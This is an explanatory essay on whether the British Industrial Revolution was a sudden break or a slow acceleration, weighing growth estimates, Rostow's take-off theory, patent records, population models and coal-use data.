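# Was the Industrial Revolution a Sudden Break or a Slow Acceleration?

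## How growth is measured and what would count as a break

The Industrial Revolution usually refers to the change, between roughly 1760 and 1850, in which British industry came to depend on coal, machinery and factories. For centuries before it, income per person in most of the world rose very slowly or not at all. Afterwards it rose decade after decade, first in Britain and then in other countries. Historians agree on that contrast but disagree about whether growth increased sharply within a few decades or sped up gradually over two centuries or more.

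The best-known inventions and openings have fairly firm dates.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1712 | Thomas Newcomen's steam engine, for pumping water out of mines |
| c. 1764 | James Hargreaves's spinning jenny |
| 1769 | Patents for James Watt's improved steam engine and Richard Arkwright's water frame, a spinning machine |
| 1771 | Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford, an early factory |
| 1779 | Samuel Crompton's spinning mule |
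| 1785 | Edmund Cartwright's first patent for a power loom |
| 1825 | Stockton and Darlington Railway |
| 1830 | Liverpool and Manchester Railway |

Economic growth has no exact dates, and two careful readers can draw opposite conclusions from the same table. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, estimates that Britain's total output grew by 0.49 percent a year in the first half of the eighteenth century and 2.08 percent in the first half of the nineteenth, a fourfold acceleration. Output per person grew by 0.74 percent a year in that later period, but it had grown by 0.82 percent a year in England between the 1650s and 1700, before the first cotton mill. The two measures differ because population shrank slightly in the late seventeenth century and grew by 1.34 percent a year in the early nineteenth.

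The length of the transition also matters to people who use it as a benchmark for other changes. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence to be "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed", and so to unfold over a decade instead of a century, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. This forecast assumes that the Industrial Revolution lasted about a hundred years. If it lasted thirty years or three hundred, the same calculation would give three years or thirty.

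### Output, productivity and trend

Economists measure the size of an economy by its gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services it produces in a year. Final goods exclude the flour a baker turns into bread, because the price of the bread already includes it. GDP divided by population is output per person, which is also average income. CORE Econ's *Prosperity, inequality, and planetary limits*, a chapter of an economics textbook, lists what this average leaves out, including free time, unsold work within the household, and how income is shared. In Britain, the last omission is large. Broadberry puts average income at about $800 on the eve of the Black Death, the plague that reached England in 1348, and at about $3,000 in the mid-nineteenth century, both in 1990 prices. Yet around 20 percent of the English still lived at bare subsistence in the nineteenth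 century, compared with 40 percent before the plague.

Output can grow because there are more workers, fields and machines, or because the same workers, fields and machines yield more. Total factor productivity (TFP) stands for the second possibility, and growth accounting separates the two. In its simplest form:

growth of output = α × growth of capital + β × growth of labour + growth of TFP

The weights α and β are the shares of capital and labour in the cost of production. Broadberry adds land and education as inputs. Economists cannot observe TFP directly, so they calculate it as what remains after the subtraction, which means it includes any errors in the other terms. The economist Moses Abramovitz called it "some sort of measure of our ignorance". On Broadberry's figures, British output grew by 1.08 percent a year from the 1690s to the 1830s, of which TFP contributed 0.31 points. Output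 per person grew by 0.34 percent a year, and TFP contributed the same 0.31 points. Better methods thus explain under a third of the growth in total output and about nine tenths of the growth in output per person.

Harvests, wars and slumps make output rise and fall from year to year, and trend growth is the rate that remains once a statistician has removed these swings. They are hard to remove because they are so large. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, found that the variance of annual growth was 35 to 250 times that of trend growth. They tried two methods. A smoothing filter, which lets the trend bend a little every year, produced margins of error so wide that trend growth did not differ significantly between any two periods. Fitting straight lines joined at corners produced narrow margins and clear structural breaks, which are dates when the trend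 changes by more than chance would explain. But this method assumes that the trend has corners, and Crafts and Mills chose the dates by eye, so the narrow margins are valid only if the trend was straight between those dates. They preferred a curve for total output.

### Why steady growth looks sudden

An economy that grows by the same percentage every year adds a larger amount every year, because the percentage applies to a larger base. If output starts at Y₀ and grows at rate g, then after t years it is Y = Y₀eᵍᵗ. On an ordinary graph, output looks flat for a long time and then climbs steeply, even though g never changes.

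*J curve*, a Portland State University teaching page, gives the example of a population that starts at 10,000 and grows at a constant 0.22 percent a year for six thousand years. The last two columns below show each point's height as a share of the full graph, first on an ordinary scale and then on a logarithmic scale that starts at 10,000.

| Year | Population | Height, ordinary scale | Height, logarithmic scale |
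|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 1000 | 90,300 | 0% | 17% |
| 2000 | 815,000 | 0.02% | 33% |
| 3000 | 7.35 million | 0.1% | 50% |
| 4000 | 66.3 million | 1% | 67% |
| 5000 | 599 million | 11% | 83% |
| 6000 | 5.4 billion | 100% | 100% |

Nothing dramatic happens around year 5000, but the ordinary scale makes it look as if something does. Extending the graph by another thousand years moves the bend later too, and year 6000 is then at about 11 percent of the graph's height.

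A logarithmic scale, also called a ratio scale, gives equal distances to equal ratios, so 1 to 2 is as far as 2 to 4. Taking logarithms turns the formula into log Y = log Y₀ + gt, a straight line with slope g. A steeper line means faster growth, as CORE Econ's *Uneven development on a global scale* explains, and the growth rate changes only when the slope does. The popular "hockey stick" graph of world income, flat for centuries and then nearly vertical, exaggerates the suddenness of the acceleration because it uses an ordinary scale, on which even steady growth curves upward. The acceleration is still real, since British output does not follow a straight line on a logarithmic graph, and the debate is over whether the slope changed abruptly or gradually.

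Doubling time expresses the same slope in years. Setting Y equal to 2Y₀ gives t = 0.693/g, or about 70 divided by the percentage rate. Crafts and Mills put trend growth of output per person at 0.03 percent a year before 1663, 0.27 percent from 1707 to 1822, and 1.03 percent after that. At those rates output per person doubles in about 2,300, 257 and 67 years. (Between 1663 and 1707 came a spurt of 0.84 percent, or 83 years.)

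An economy may not keep growing at the same rate long enough for income to double. Growth of 0.27 percent a year for 115 years raises income by only 36 percent. Doubling times are also very imprecise when growth is close to zero. The 95 percent confidence interval around the 0.03 percent estimate runs from 0.00 to 0.06 percent, so income could take about 1,150 years to double, or much longer, or never double at all.

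### Level, rate and the way growth is produced

The Black Death caused a break in the level of English income. It killed a third of the population within three years and left the survivors with more land and equipment each. Crafts and Mills estimate that output per person jumped by 36 percent and then returned to its earlier trend growth rate of 0.03 percent. The St. Louis Fed's *From Ye Olde Stagnation to Modern Growth in England* (2023) likewise finds no clear trend in output per person after the plague ended, although the population kept falling until 1450 and then recovered.

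Thomas Malthus (1766–1834) proposed the classic explanation of such stagnation. In a Malthusian economy, a better plough or a new crop raises income only for a time. Higher income lets more children survive, so more people later work the same land. Each additional worker adds less output than the one before, and income per person falls until the gain is gone. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) trace this pattern in *When Did Growth Begin?* by plotting real wages against population. England's population halved from 1300 to 1450 while wages rose, then grew from 1450 to 1600 while wages fell. By 1630 both were back almost exactly at their 1300 levels.

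If productivity had risen in between, the same number of workers would have earned more. Bouscasse and colleagues write this as w = φ + a − αl, where w, a and l are the logarithms of the real wage, total factor productivity and labour, φ is a constant that includes the fixed supply of land, and α is how strongly extra workers depress wages. They can solve for a once they know wages, population and α. They find no productivity growth before 1600, growth of 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 percent per decade between 1810 and 1860.

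In the same model, the pull back towards low income was weak. A doubling of real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and it took more than a hundred years to regain half the population lost to a plague. Incomes in a Malthusian economy could therefore stay high for generations and still fall back, so a century of high incomes is not enough to show a break. For this reason the economist Simon Kuznets looked for rising output per person together with a growing population before speaking of modern growth.

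Most of the debate in the literature is about a break in the growth rate, and the estimated size of that break depends partly on what a model allows to change. As steam power spread, production relied less on land. Bouscasse and colleagues let the weight of land in their model fall accordingly, and they report that they would otherwise find a much larger break in productivity in 1810.

An economy can also change how it produces growth without changing its growth rate. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, starts from Adam Smith, who in 1776 expected every country to grow towards the "full complement of riches" that its soil, climate and situation allowed, and then stop. Smith thought Holland had nearly reached this limit, and Dutch growth had in fact slowed towards the end of the seventeenth century. Food, fibres, firewood and fodder for draught animals all competed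 for the same land, so producing more of one left less land for the others. Coal eased this constraint, first by supplying heat and later, through the steam engine, by supplying motion.

Wrigley doubts that the rate of English growth per head changed much between the early seventeenth century and the mid-nineteenth. Wrigley thinks growth was new in that it lasted, even with the population growing by about 1.7 percent a year in the early nineteenth century. Growth that will eventually level off may look the same for a hundred years as growth that will continue, so output figures from the period cannot show whether Wrigley is right. The argument depends on evidence about energy and on the assumption that England without coal would have stalled as the Dutch did, which is plausible but based on a single case.

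### National accounts for centuries without statistics

Official British national accounts began only after the Second World War. For 1270 to 1870, the main source is a reconstruction that Broadberry published in 2015 with Bruce Campbell, Alexander Klein, Mark Overton and Bas van Leeuwen. They estimated the annual output of farming, industry and services, and added the three together.

The team estimated farm output by multiplying the acreage of each crop by its yield, and the number of animals by the share that were producing and the output per animal. The data come from manorial accounts up to 1492, inventories of dead farmers' estates from 1553 to 1720, and farmers' account books after that. For industrial output before 1700, they used whatever evidence survives: customs records for wool and cloth, duties for tin, known blast furnaces for iron, and book titles for printing. They estimated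 services from trade, shipping and government revenue. To combine the sectors, they took each sector's share of the economy in 1841 and projected it backwards with price and output series. The population figures come from parish registers from 1541 onwards, and from counts of tenants on a sample of manors before that.

The reconstruction is weakest between 1492 and 1553, where no farm records exist and the team inferred food output from prices and wages. The team also assumed that housing and domestic service grew in line with population, so the estimates cannot show any gain per person in those sectors. *British Economic Growth* (1962), the pioneering study by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, shows how much such assumptions can matter. Harley, in *Foundations of British Quantitative Economic History*, points out that population supplied the main trend for nearly three quarters of their eighteenth-century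 index, and foreign trade supplied the trend for much of manufacturing. The index speeds up in the 1740s because population did, and in the 1780s because trade did. Using those turning points as evidence that population or trade drove growth is therefore close to circular.

Later revisions also raised the estimated starting point. Estimates of British output around 1850 have moved little since Deane and Cole, so a lower growth rate before 1850 implies a richer country in 1760. Deane and Cole had output per head rising by 87 percent between 1760 and 1831, while the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, writing in 1985, had 29 percent. Wrigley calculates that the lower figure makes the economy of 1760 about 60 percent larger than Deane and Cole had supposed.

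A deeper dispute is about the method itself. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, adds up wages, rents and profits, which should in principle equal output, and finds incomes during the Industrial Revolution no higher than four hundred years earlier. He assumes that the number of days people worked each year stayed the same. Broadberry objects that the working year lengthened greatly, so yearly output could rise even if daily wages did not. Broadberry is a party to this dispute, but Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf reached a similar result by comparing daily wages with yearly contracts. Bouscasse and colleagues, who use Clark's wage series, find productivity 96 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500, whereas Clark's estimates show almost no change. The balance of evidence favours some growth before 1760, though its pace is too uncertain to justify estimates to two decimal places.

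The territory covered also changes in 1700, from England to Great Britain, which adds Wales and Scotland. Crafts and Mills quote figures for that year that put output per person at £12.68 in England and £12.24 in Great Britain, with populations of 5.2 and 6.2 million. Joining the raw numbers would create a false jump of about 15 percent in total output and a false drop of 3 or 4 percent per person. Broadberry avoids both by setting each series to 100 in 1700, but comparing growth before and after that date still means comparing two different populations.

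### The main positions

In 1960, Walt Rostow argued that Britain went through a take-off, two decades at the end of the eighteenth century when investment jumped and growth became self-sustaining. Present-day defenders of a sharp break after 1760 place it in technology. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Joel Mokyr* (2025) summarizes Mokyr's view that innovations began to follow one another in a self-generating process. Crafts and Harley see a slow acceleration, because the fast-growing industries were at first a small part of a large, slow-growing economy. Historians who study occupations argue for an earlier start, with workers leaving farming for crafts and manufacturing well before the factories. Growth theorists such as Oded Galor add an intermediate stage, the post-Malthusian regime, in which income per person rises even though higher income still speeds up population growth. Rondo Cameron called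 the term "Industrial Revolution" a misnomer.

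## Rostow's take-off and why the evidence did not bear it out

Walt Rostow (1916–2003), an American economic historian, dated Britain's transition to the two decades from 1783 to 1802. In his 1956 article *The Take-off into Self-sustained Growth*, he proposed that an economy transforms itself within "two or three decades" and that growth afterwards is "more or less automatic". He called those decades the take-off, by analogy with an aircraft that is prepared on the ground, needs a short burst of power, and then keeps flying.

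The idea mattered beyond economic history. Rostow gave his 1960 book, *The Stages of Economic Growth*, the subtitle *A Non-Communist Manifesto*. Smith, in *Historical growth modelling*, describes it as a rival to Marx's account of history and says Rostow hoped that growth in poor countries would stop the spread of communism. If one push could make growth permanent, foreign aid could pay for it. Easterly (2006), in *Reliving the 1950s*, finds little evidence for this story, which he calls the original justification for foreign aid.

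### Three conditions within two decades

Rostow thought that a long preparation came before the take-off. In *The Five Stages of Growth* (1960), the summary chapter of his book, he started from a traditional society in which output per head has a ceiling because people do not regularly apply science to production. During the preparation, banks and transport spread, some manufacturers adopt new methods, and an effective national state takes shape. He claimed that these slow changes reach a point at which the old obstacles give way and growth becomes the normal condition of the economy. In *The Take-Off*, a later chapter, he traced the start to "a particular sharp stimulus", such as a political revolution, a new technology or a jump in export prices.

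Deaver (1970), in *An Empirical Examination of W. W. Rostow's Historical Stages of Economic Development*, sets out the three conditions that Rostow required together for a take-off. Net investment, what a country adds to its capital after replacing what has worn out, had to rise from 5 percent of national income or less to over 10 percent. At least one substantial manufacturing industry had to grow fast. The country also needed political and social institutions, old or new, that would spread the expansion and keep it going.

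The third condition explains why Rostow allowed about twenty years for take-off. Earlier economies also had industrial booms, but the booms died out. In *The Stages of Economic Growth*, an article that preceded the book, Rostow (1959) argued that an economy has taken off only when it can suffer a serious shock, move its capital into other uses and start growing again, which takes longer than a single boom.

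Some statistics supported 1783 as the starting date for Britain. Deane (1965), in *The First Industrial Revolution*, notes that foreign trade rose steeply after the slump of 1781, and that by T. S. Ashton's count more than half of the eighteenth century's growth in coal shipments came after 1782.

The importance of 10 percent comes from a growth model named after the economists Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar. Its central quantity is the capital-output ratio, the amount of extra capital that an economy needs in order to produce one more unit of output a year. If the ratio is stable, then:

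growth of output = share of income invested ÷ capital-output ratio

Suppose a country has an income of £100 million, a capital-output ratio of 4, and a population that grows by 1 percent a year. If it invests £5 million, its income rises by £1.25 million, or 1.25 percent. Population growth offsets 1 percentage point of that, so income per person grows by about 0.25 percent a year and takes 280 years to double. If the country invests £10 million, income grows by 2.5 percent and income per person by about 1.5 percent, which doubles it in 47 years. Doubling investment makes income per person grow six times as fast, because population growth offsets the same 1 percentage point in both cases.

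The model does not explain why a poor country would start to save twice as much. Rostow's answer was the leading sector, a young industry that uses new technology and grows much faster than the rest of the economy. In Britain this was cotton. A cotton mill produced more per worker than hand spinners did, and its owner put much of the profit into more machinery. The mill also needed machines and buildings from other firms, and its workers needed housing, food and shops in a growing town. As suppliers expanded, they too had profits to invest.

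Rostow also held that every industry's growth slows as it ages. An economy therefore keeps growing only if new leading sectors replace the old ones, as railways, coal and iron did after cotton, and steel, chemicals and electricity did after them.

### The investment figures

The International Economic Association held a conference on Rostow's theory at Konstanz, Germany, in 1960, and published the papers in 1963. Simon Kuznets's *Notes on the Take-Off* was the most damaging. Kuznets argued that a stage of growth needs features that the stages before and after it lack, and that Rostow had not shown that the take-off had any. Much of what Rostow placed in the take-off, such as better farming and transport, had by his own account begun during the preparatory stage. Kuznets also regretted that Rostow had not specified what distinguishes modern growth from older kinds.

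The claim that investment doubled was easier to check, and Kuznets had collected long-run estimates from researchers in a dozen countries. The table gives the results for the seven countries that Deaver discusses. "Share" means net investment as a percentage of national product.

| Country | Rostow's take-off | What the estimates show | Rise from about 5 to over 10 percent in that period? |
|---|---|---|---|
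| Britain | 1783–1802 | 5.5% in 1740–70, 6.5% in 1770–1800, 10% only in the 1860s | No |
| United States | 1843–60 | No estimates before 1869 | Unknown |
| Germany | 1850–73 | 8.4% in the 1850s, 11.6% in the 1870s | No, the share was already well above 5% |
| Sweden | 1868–90 | About 5.5% in the 1860s, 10% only in the 1930s | No |
| Japan | 1878–1900 | 6.7% in 1887–96, still under 10% in 1900 | No |
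| Canada | 1896–1914 | A rise much like the one Rostow predicted | Roughly |
| Argentina | from 1935 | Well above 10% in 1900–30, lower in the 1930s and the war, 11.5% in 1945–54 | No, the share had been above 10% before |

Only Canada fits the pattern, and even its starting point is doubtful. Rostow named Canada before the 1890s and Argentina before 1914 as countries where investment could exceed 5 percent before the take-off, because they first had to build railways and other costly works. This exception explains the Argentine figures, but it also removes the low starting rate that was supposed to mark the change.

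Kuznets conceded that the evidence was "not conclusive". For the United States, Germany, Sweden and Japan, the investment estimates begin close to Rostow's starting date or after it, so nobody could say how low investment had been earlier. In *Economic Structure and Economic Growth* (1959), the economist Everett Hagen, Rostow's colleague at MIT, suspected that income per head had accelerated gradually everywhere and that the change looked sudden only because the statistics started late.

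The British series is the longest and provides the strongest evidence against the theory. Investment was about 4 percent of national income between 1700 and 1740, and it took well over a century to reach 10 percent. The average for 1770–1800 was 6.5 percent. The share may have been higher in the last few years of the century, but it had not passed 10 percent and stayed there, because it was still rising slowly toward that level after 1800. The figures also contradict Rostow's account of the next stage, the "drive to maturity", which he dated in Britain from 1803 to 1850. He expected a country to invest 10 to 20 percent of its income throughout that stage.

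Kuznets relied on Phyllis Deane for much of the English material, so her conclusion is not independent of his. But by the time she revised her book in 1979, she had more evidence, including new estimates by the economic historian Charles Feinstein. She put investment at about 5 percent of income in the late seventeenth century and about 10 percent in the late 1850s, and found "no convincing support" for a doubling at any point between 1750 and 1850.

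Deane accepted that investment grew. Landowners were enclosing fields, towns were paving streets, and canal building accelerated in the last three decades of the eighteenth century. But the population of England and Wales rose by about half between 1751 and 1801, and by her estimate real income probably doubled. Investment therefore had to rise by half to keep up with the number of workers, and more than double before its share of income could rise.

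Nicholas Crafts's estimates from the 1980s reach 10 percent sooner, partly because they count gross investment, which includes the replacement of worn-out capital. They put the investment share at roughly 6 percent in 1760, 7 percent in 1780, 8 percent in 1801 and 12 percent in 1831. On these figures the share doubled during the Industrial Revolution, contrary to Deane's conclusion, but the doubling took about seventy years, and the share rose by only about one percentage point in Rostow's two decades.

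Investment rose slowly partly because early cotton spinning needed little fixed capital. Deane describes spinners who set up powered machinery in an old barn, a corn mill or part of a house. In early textile factories, buildings and plant made up no more than a seventh or an eighth of the capital, and the rest went on raw cotton, unsold goods and wages. The cotton industry could therefore grow very fast without a large increase in national saving. Its heaviest investment came only in the 1830s and early 1840s, when the number of spindles nearly doubled and the number of power looms quadrupled.

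Railways were much more expensive. At the end of 1825 Britain had between 300 and 400 miles of public iron railway, which had probably cost less than £2 million. By 1840 investors had put nearly £50 million into railways. In 1847 more than a quarter of a million men were building new lines, and railway spending, including the cost of running trains, came to about a tenth of national income. Deane concludes that if British investment ever rose sharply, it did so in the middle decades of the nineteenth century. By Rostow's investment test, Britain would therefore have taken off around the time he considered it mature.

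The share of income invested also rose too little to explain Britain's faster growth by itself. If the capital-output ratio is stable, growth can quadruple only if that share quadruples. Broadberry's estimates have British output growing about four times as fast in the early nineteenth century as in the early eighteenth, but on Kuznets's figures the share rose only from 4 percent to less than 10. Britain must therefore have been getting more output from each pound of new capital. This fits Broadberry's finding that total factor productivity accounted for most of the growth in output per person, and it supports Hagen's view that theorists should have put technical progress, rather than capital, at the centre of growth.

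### Rostow's retreat to leading sectors

Rostow replied, with some justification, that his critics had mistaken a result for a cause. In his 1959 article, he described the take-off as, in essence, rapid growth in a few industries that use modern techniques. He presented 10 percent investment as a result of this growth, and called defining the take-off by that figure "essentially tautological". This was fair, because if the capital-output ratio is fixed, a country that invests more grows faster by arithmetic, and the investment share adds nothing to the explanation.

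He returned to the point in the early 1980s in *Development: The Political Economy of the Marshallian Long Period*, a memoir of his work on growth. He argued that fast-growing industries had largely caused the rise in investment, and that higher incomes then increased demand for those industries' products. He repeated his statement in the 1963 volume that higher investment was "at least as much the result of prior growth as a cause". He thought economists had seized on the investment rate because the growth models of the 1950s treated it as an independent cause.

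The reply is reasonable as economics but does not rescue the original claim. The 1960 book made the rise in investment a necessary condition of take-off, so the rise should appear in the figures even if it was an effect. In most of the countries in the table, investment did not rise on time. Albert Fishlow, an economic historian who reviewed the conference volume, concluded that Rostow had two theories, one about industries and one about national totals, and never joined them. He thought the theory about industries was much better.

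Historians can test parts of Rostow's take-off theory by tracing what a leading industry bought and whom it trained. Fishlow did this for American railways, which Rostow had credited with helping to create the country's machinery industry before 1860. He found that nearly all the firms that built locomotives grew out of workshops that already served textile mills and steamboats. The railways' more distinctive contribution was their repair shops, which trained mechanics across the country.

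The timing is much harder to test. Rostow did not say how large a leading sector must be, how fast it must grow, or how much of the growth elsewhere it must account for. A cotton industry that grows quickly while national totals rise slowly therefore fits both his amended theory and the slow-acceleration view. He also defined a take-off as leading to self-sustaining growth, so a boom that fades does not count as one, and an observer can identify a take-off only decades later.

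In *The World Economy* (1978), Rostow also extended the British take-off to 1830 and called 1783 to 1802 an "initial surge". The take-off now lasted forty-seven years, well beyond the two or three decades he proposed in 1956 but still much shorter than the two centuries that some gradualists have in mind. Nothing in the investment figures singles out 1830 as the end of the take-off.

Parts of Rostow's theory have held up. Individual industries do grow explosively and then slow down, as cotton did after 1780 and railways did in the 1840s. Investment did rise to 10 percent or more of British income, though over several generations. The kind of capital manufacturers held also changed. Deane describes an early eighteenth-century manufacturer whose money was mostly in raw materials and goods on their way to customers, so he could switch trades at short notice. Later manufacturers had their money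 in specialized buildings and machines and could not easily switch. This change began in the late eighteenth century, as Rostow's dates would suggest, but most of the investment came only with the power looms and railways of the 1830s and 1840s.

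## The present case for a sharp break after 1760

Current defenders of a sharp break accept most of the criticism of Rostow. They agree that investment rose slowly and that national income did not leap upward in twenty years. They argue that innovation began to sustain itself after about 1760, with new techniques continually leading to further ones.

In *A Culture of Growth*, Joel Mokyr contrasts the sustained innovation of the Industrial Revolution with the water mill, the horse collar and the printing press. Each changed the industry that adopted it, but further progress then slowed or stopped. The economic historian Robert Allen likewise sees earlier inventions as one-offs and those of the eighteenth century as the start of a continuing stream. Mokyr attributes the change to the growth of knowledge, and Allen to Britain's high wages and cheap coal. Neither denies that there was growth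 before 1760, but Mokyr notes in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution* that stagnation or decline followed growth in earlier economies.

The argument that national income conceals this break has three steps:

1. After about 1760, invention became continuous.
2. Population growth absorbed much of the gain in output.
3. Income per person therefore rose slowly, although the economy had changed abruptly.

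The last step holds only if the gain was large and sudden and population growth took most of it.

### How invention could become continuous

A Nobel Prize (2025) summary of Mokyr's work distinguishes two kinds of useful knowledge. Prescriptive knowledge consists of the instructions, drawings and recipes for making something work, while propositional knowledge describes the regularities in nature that explain why it works. Before the Industrial Revolution, inventors relied mainly on prescriptive knowledge, which offers little guidance on what to try next.

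Each kind of knowledge can add to the other. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) gives the example of Evangelista Torricelli, who discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643. Otto von Guericke then built a vacuum pump, and this line of work led to Denis Papin's model steam engine of 1707. Technology also gave scientists better instruments, such as the telescope and the microscope.

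Such a loop could produce a break without any sudden cause. If every 100 inventions prompt 90 more, which prompt 81, and so on, the twentieth round brings only 12. If every 100 prompt 110 instead, the twentieth round brings 673. A small improvement in how well inventors build on each other's work can therefore turn a temporary burst into lasting progress. But the two cases look much alike in the first few rounds, so a break of this kind would be hard to see at first. Mokyr also thinks that the conditions for it, such as open competition between ideas, grew steadily stronger in Europe between 1450 and 1750.

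### What the patent records show

Patents are the main statistical evidence that invention became continuous. According to the Economics Observatory, England granted about seven a year until the 1750s and about 500 a year by the 1840s, a doubling roughly every fifteen years. MacLeod and Nuvolari, in *Patents and Industrialisation*, follow the economist Richard Sullivan in dating the start of the upward trend to 1757. Sullivan's *The Revolution of Ideas* (1990) found that patenting accelerated soon after 1760 in the industries famous for new technology, but also that there was considerable inventive activity in other industries. He concluded that there was probably no leading technological sector, which distinguishes this version of the break from Rostow's.

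Patent counts are an imperfect measure of invention. Officials did not check whether an invention was new or useful, and inventors patented perpetual motion machines. The counts also miss unpatented inventions such as Samuel Crompton's spinning mule. A patent for England and Wales cost about £100, one or two years' pay for a skilled worker, so many inventors did not buy one. MacLeod and Nuvolari add that patents had as much to do with attracting investment as with inventing. Patent numbers could therefore rise because patents became fashionable or useful in business.

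The law also changed shortly before the upturn. From 1734 patentees routinely had to file a written description of their invention, and in 1752 the Privy Council, the monarch's advisory body, left patent disputes to the ordinary courts. But these changes made patents more expensive to obtain or enforce, so they are more likely to have discouraged applications than to have caused the rise. Evidence from farming also suggests that more than patent law was involved. O'Brien, in *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture in Global Economic History?*, reports no clear upward trend until after the 1760s in either patents for farm implements or books on good farming practice, which could be published without a patent.

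Simple counts also give Watt's steam engine the same weight as a minor improvement to a furnace. *Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero, 2021) therefore ranks all 13,070 English patents from 1700 to 1850 by importance. It combines three measures: how often contemporary technical and legal publications cited a patent, how many modern histories of technology mention it, and how many biographical reference works include the inventor. It classes the top 0.5 percent, about 65 patents, as macroinventions, Mokyr's term for radically new ideas with no clear precedent. It classes the rest as microinventions, which improve or adapt existing techniques.

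The yearly numbers of macroinventions fit a random process whose average rate rose smoothly through the eighteenth century and peaked early in the nineteenth, with no cluster around 1760 or any other date. Microinventions did cluster, and they came later. By 1800, more than half of the macroinventions had appeared, but only 16 percent of the microinventions. The power loom followed this pattern. Edmund Cartwright's original machine had serious defects and became productive only after Thomas Johnson and Richard Roberts improved it.

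These results support Mokyr's claim that major inventions led to long series of improvements, but they give less support to a sudden start. Nuvolari and colleagues found that steady growth of about 3.6 percent a year from 1700 to 1850 fits the number of microinventions nearly as well as a curve that allows the growth rate to rise. They did not test for a break in 1757, and a smooth curve can miss one. Still, part of the apparent surge after 1760 may be steady percentage growth from a very low starting point.

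### How fast the population could grow

On Broadberry's figures, nearly two thirds of the growth in total output in the first half of the nineteenth century went to supporting more people at the existing level of income.

Tepper and Borowiecki (2015), in *Accounting for breakout in Britain*, measure the change in a way that allows for this. They ask how fast a population could grow without living standards falling. In the simplest version of their model, the supply of land is fixed and:

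growth of income per person = growth of TFP − land's share of income × population growth

Living standards stay constant when the two terms on the right are equal. The fastest sustainable population growth is therefore TFP growth divided by land's share. If TFP grows by 0.5 percent a year and landowners receive 25 percent of national income, the population can grow by 2 percent a year. If land's share is only 10 percent, it can grow by 5 percent, because extra workers matter less when production depends less on land. For Britain, Tepper and Borowiecki also allow for more capital per worker and for additions to usable land:

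sustainable population growth = (growth of TFP + capital's share × growth of capital per worker) ÷ land's share + growth of usable land

In Tepper and Borowiecki's model, population growth speeds up as people become richer, peaks, and then slows. While the sustainable rate is below this peak, the population eventually grows fast enough to use up every gain in productivity. Once the sustainable rate is above the peak, the population cannot keep up, and income per person keeps rising. They compare this to pouring water into a leaky bucket so fast that it overflows.

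The table gives their estimates, with population and income growth calculated from their other figures. All columns except land's share are in percent per year.

| Period | TFP growth | Land's share of income | Population growth | Growth of income per person | Sustainable population growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–60 | 0.31 | 23% | 0.33 | 0.37 | 1.94 |
| 1760–80 | 0.04 | 22% | 0.68 | −0.04 | 0.51 |
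| 1780–1800 | 0.41 | 19% | 1.04 | 0.34 | 2.83 |
| 1800–30 | 0.57 | 16% | 1.44 | 0.46 | 4.31 |
| 1830–60 | 0.88 | 11% | 1.18 | 1.32 | 13.19 |

Income per person grew at almost the same rate in 1780–1800 as in 1700–60, but the population was growing three times as fast. Income growth alone therefore doesn't show that the sustainable rate of population growth had risen by almost half. By 1830–60, that rate was about nine times the fastest population growth Britain ever recorded.

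In the same model, population growth of 1.44 percent a year in 1800–30, multiplied by a land share of 16 percent, reduced the growth of income per person by 0.23 percentage points a year. Without population growth, income per person would have grown by 0.69 percent a year instead of 0.46. If the total stock of machines and buildings had stayed the same with fewer workers to share it, the reduction would have been about 0.7 points, and income per person would have grown by 1.15 percent. The same two calculations for 1700–60 give 0.45 and 0.51 percent. Population growth therefore did conceal an acceleration, but even without it, income per person would have grown only about one and a half times to a little over twice as fast in 1800–30 as in 1700–60.

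Much of the final rise to 13 percent comes from dividing by land's share, which fell by half. If land's share had stayed at 23 percent, the sustainable rate in 1830–60 would have been about 6.6 percent. No real population could grow by 13 percent a year, so the figure is best read as a sign that land had almost stopped limiting income.

The dates also fit poorly with a break in 1760. The sustainable rate fell sharply between 1760 and 1780, perhaps because of the Seven Years' War and the American Revolution, and its largest rise came after 1830. In 1700–60, it was already above the highest recorded rate of population growth, about 1.5 percent. Tepper and Borowiecki concede that, apart from the dip after 1760, a smooth curve from 1600 onward could describe their results equally well.

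The estimates of land's share are uncertain too. Tepper and Borowiecki prefer a series based on work by Gregory Clark and Robert Allen, which agrees better with independent figures for rents. Broadberry's data on farm employment imply a share of only 14 percent in 1700–60. With that share and the other inputs unchanged, the sustainable rate rises only slightly before 1800, from about 3.0 percent in 1700–60 to 3.5 percent in 1780–1800.

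### Coal and the energy ceiling

Energy use may show a change that income does not. In *The Path to Sustained Growth*, Wrigley treats the limit that land set on production before coal as a limit on energy, because nearly all energy came from plants, which capture only a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches them. Coal is plant energy stored over millions of years, so this limit did not apply to it.

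The first column of figures below gives Wrigley's estimates of coal use per person in England and Wales, as *Changing Living Spaces* reproduces them. Coal's share of all energy comes from his totals in an article on VoxEU.

| Decade | Coal energy per person (megajoules a year) | Annual growth since previous row | Coal's share of all energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1560s | 2,039 | – | 11% |
| 1600s | 3,153 | 1.1% | 19% |
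| 1650s | 6,772 | 1.5% | 33% |
| 1700s | 14,719 | 1.6% | 50% |
| 1750s | 21,403 | 0.8% | 61% |
| 1800s | 41,373 | 1.3% | 79% |

Coal use per person grew faster between 1600 and 1700 than after 1760, and coal already supplied half of all energy before Newcomen built his engine. Wrigley himself describes the increase as remarkably uniform over three centuries.

A steadily growing economy can still pass a fixed limit, but the date depends on where the limit is. Wrigley calculates that plants in England and Wales might in theory have captured as much energy each year as 56 million tons of coal contain. The two countries burned about 14 million tons of coal a year in 1800–09 and 58 million in 1850–59 (at about 29 gigajoules per ton), so they passed this limit around 1850. The practical limit was much lower, because much of the land was too steep or poor to farm and animals used most of the energy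 in their food just to stay alive. The economy could have passed that lower limit long before 1850.

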